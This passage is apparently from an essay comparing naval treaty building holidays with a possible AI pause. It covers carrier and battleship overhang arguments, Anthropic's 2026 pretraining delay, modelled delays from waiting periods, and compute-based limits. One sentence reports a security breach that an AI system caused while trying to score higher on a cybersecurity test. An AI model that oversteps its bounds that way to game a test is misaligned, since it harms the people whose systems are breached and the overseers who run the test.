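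Heninger had not considered the naval treaties until a commenter on LessWrong suggested them. The commenter pointed out that after the treaties ended, the United States built only ten battleships but 141 aircraft carriers, and argued that carriers mattered most because they could defeat every other kind of warship.

The commenter counted each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a fleet carrier. By that count, the US Navy went from 7.3 carriers before the war (seven fleet carriers and one escort carrier) to 61.2 in 1945, about 8.4 times as many. The tonnage of the whole navy rose nearly sixfold, from just under 2 million in 1940 to about 11.3 million in 1945. The commenter said that aircraft had improved throughout the halt, so the navy gained the benefit all at once when it made an all-out effort. The commenter expected something similar after an AI pause, because chips and small-scale methods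 would have improved in the meantime.

Heninger then looked at the total tonnage of many navies between 1865 and 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. Bean, the pseudonymous writer of Naval Gazing, persuaded him not to trust them. The data mixed warships with support ships and active ships with those in reserve, and some numbers seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger found no data for the period accurate to within a factor of two. He added that the size of a rich country's navy depends mostly on the international situation, so a sudden increase may only reflect higher spending.

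The naval side of the exchange replied that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. With neither the treaties nor the war, it would not have had more than thirty fleet carriers in 1945. Carriers were also more vulnerable than the commenter had suggested. German battleships caught and sank *Glorious* in 1940, and Japanese battleships surprised a group of American escort carriers off Samar in the Philippines in 1944. The commenter accepted these exceptions but still thought carrier aircraft decided the Pacific war.

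The commenter's total of 61.2 counts 27 new fleet carriers as 1 each and the other 114 new ships as 0.3 each. It differs from the actual fleet of 1945 because it includes new ships that had been sunk and leaves out the survivors of the prewar fleet. American yards finished only seventeen carriers of the standard Essex class before Japan surrendered, so the 27 must also include nine light carriers built on cruiser hulls, each with roughly a third as many aircraft. Counting those nine as 0.3 each reduces the total to about 55. That is still more than seven times the prewar figure, so the correction does not settle the argument.

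A more serious problem is that the treaties limited carriers but never halted their construction. The US Navy put better aircraft on its carriers as they became available, so it did not build up a large backlog of unused improvements.

The timing also doesn't fit an overhang. The carrier limits expired at the end of 1936, but over the next four years American yards began only one carrier, *Hornet*. They laid the keel of the first Essex-class ship in April 1941, after France fell and Congress approved a huge naval programme. If stored progress had caused the jump, the navy should have ordered more carriers soon after the limits ended.

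Other American industries expanded just as much without a previous halt. Factories built more than ten times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940. Many of the escort carriers used merchant-ship hulls, so their numbers reflect the country's wartime shipbuilding effort more than any earlier limit on carriers.

The commenter also claimed that Japan would never have attacked if the United States had built carriers steadily. This is doubtful, because Japanese leaders knew about the American programme of 1940, and it gave them a reason to strike before the new ships were ready.

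Battleships are a fairer test, since the treaties did stop their construction. After the building holiday, Britain, the United States and Japan finished eighteen battleships between them (six, ten and two respectively). The London Treaty alone had removed 26 from their building tables. The new ships were larger on average, and the war diverted yards to other work, but the navies clearly did not make up the lost numbers. Battleships did gain a small overhang from better engines already developed for other ships, but these could not make up for a shortage of turrets.

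Bean and Heninger therefore have the better argument about the carriers. But the naval case is useful if an AI pause ends as the commenter expected, because of a war or because one power is about to gain a decisive advantage. Governments might then spend so heavily on AI that progress would be very fast with or without an overhang. Britain's experience after 1936 suggests that some specialist suppliers would struggle to keep up.

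### Partial pauses in 2026

AI companies have begun to try much shorter and narrower pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports one at OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The breach happened when an AI system was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

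*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

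Smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models' abilities to alignment and related work. By contrast, most armour workers in the 1920s had no comparable job to move to.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving future ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. To estimate the effect of these measures, Lifland used the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how fast AI might advance. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

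| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
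| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single late training run because it delays each new model. These delays only partly add up, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is a little too low. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

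In the model, a six-week delay sets developers back only 2–3 days, so they avoid more than 90 per cent of the lost time. Part of this could come from an overhang in methods. If better methods make training four times as efficient each year, a run that starts six weeks late would get about 17 per cent more out of the same chips. But the estimate does not require progress to jump when training resumes, because research with existing models continues throughout the delay and one late run may not slow that research much.

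Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's waiting period far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had previously accused Amodei of wanting to slow to 50 when he should stop, but now thinks 85 is closer to what Amodei wants. Lifland thinks even 14 days would be useful practice, but he also wants a longer wait.

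### What a pause would have to limit

Naval designers improved whatever the treaties did not restrict. An AI agreement would also have to choose what to measure, and a limit on compute alone would leave out much of what makes models better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test new methods.

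In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) sees this as bad news for agreements that would monitor large groups of chips. If a powerful model needs less compute than expected, a developer could train one on unmonitored chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covered only most of the models, so the most powerful ones may have needed more compute. The concern is still reasonable, because better algorithms will reduce the compute needed to match today's best models.

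Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that pretraining loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models through later training, much as navies kept within the tonnage limits while fitting better engines.

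Scher and colleagues propose limiting research as well as large training runs. This would reduce an overhang in methods, but it would also make expertise more likely to erode, because fewer researchers would stay in practice.

Small experiments might not build up as much progress as the overhang argument assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little or even do harm in small models but work very well in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this would slow AI research only slightly in normal conditions, because he guesses that companies test their methods on larger models every few months. Companies could not do this during a ban on large runs, so they might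 miss good methods or choose bad ones. Naval designers were similarly unable to tell from paper studies whether their weight estimates were right.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What stopped | Inputs that kept improving | Other uses for the skills | Who could restart first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–1936 | Almost all new battleships | Engines, welding and lighter guns | Many for hull builders, engine makers and designers; few for armour and turret makers | Countries that had kept suitable yards, armour plant and gun factories |
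| American carriers, 1922–1936 | Nothing completely, but the treaties limited total tonnage | Aircraft and engines | Almost all remained in use | No restart was necessary |
| Land speed record, 1939–1963 | Most progress on the record | Jet engines | Making cars and aircraft | Drivers who could get a jet engine |
| Alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933 | Legal production for drinking | General manufacturing methods | Making industrial alcohol | Foreign producers, who had never stopped |
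| A worldwide AI pause | Large training runs, and perhaps some research | Chips, if demand continued; methods, if small experiments did | Running existing models, other software and safety research | Whoever still had chips, stored models and experienced staff |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026–27 | One pretraining run | Chips and methods | Smaller-scale research and alignment work | Rival companies, which had not stopped |

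The most obvious difference is length. Britain, the United States and Japan went 14 to 16 years between starting one battleship and the next. The naval evidence about lost skills is therefore relevant to pauses of several years, but it has almost no bearing on Anthropic's six-week delay, which is unlikely to be long enough for anyone to forget how to train a model.

Even in a long pause, the AI industry would probably keep more of its skills than the battleship industry did. If companies could still run and sell existing models, they would need many of the same engineers and data centres. They would be more like a turbine maker with merchant orders than an armour works. The people who manage the largest training runs might be more like the turret makers, since much of their experience comes from problems that smaller runs do not have.

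Software is much easier to preserve than a workshop. A company can store a trained model with its code and data, make exact copies, and run it again years later. Nobody could do that with the skill of the American armour makers who left the industry. Some AI knowledge is also tacit, such as how to recognise that a training run is going wrong, and could be lost during a long pause. But a stored model would give a new team far more to start from than a set of drawings would give new shipbuilders.

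Easy copying makes a pause harder to enforce, because someone could steal a stored model or keep working on it in secret. Japan hid *Yamato*'s size but still had to enlarge its shipyards, whereas a developer with enough chips could work in an ordinary-looking data centre.

The comparison is weakest for AI systems that do research themselves. A battleship could not help design its successor, but AI models already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. Existing models could keep doing this work during a pause on training new ones. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, assessed how much AI models were speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

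*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, but puts the share at less than half. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, with labour including work by both people and AI.

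If AI quadruples the effective amount of labour but compute stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast by the formula. If compute quadruples too, progress is four times as fast. If a pause cut the compute for experiments to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would fall to about 35 per cent of its previous rate. The formula may not hold for such a large cut, but it suggests that new methods could keep accumulating at a slower pace even under a strict limit on compute.

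An overhang in methods is more plausible for AI than it was for battleships. Battleship designers had to wait for other industries to improve the parts they needed, but AI companies could keep thousands of copies of their existing models working on better methods throughout a pause, unless the agreement also limited that research.
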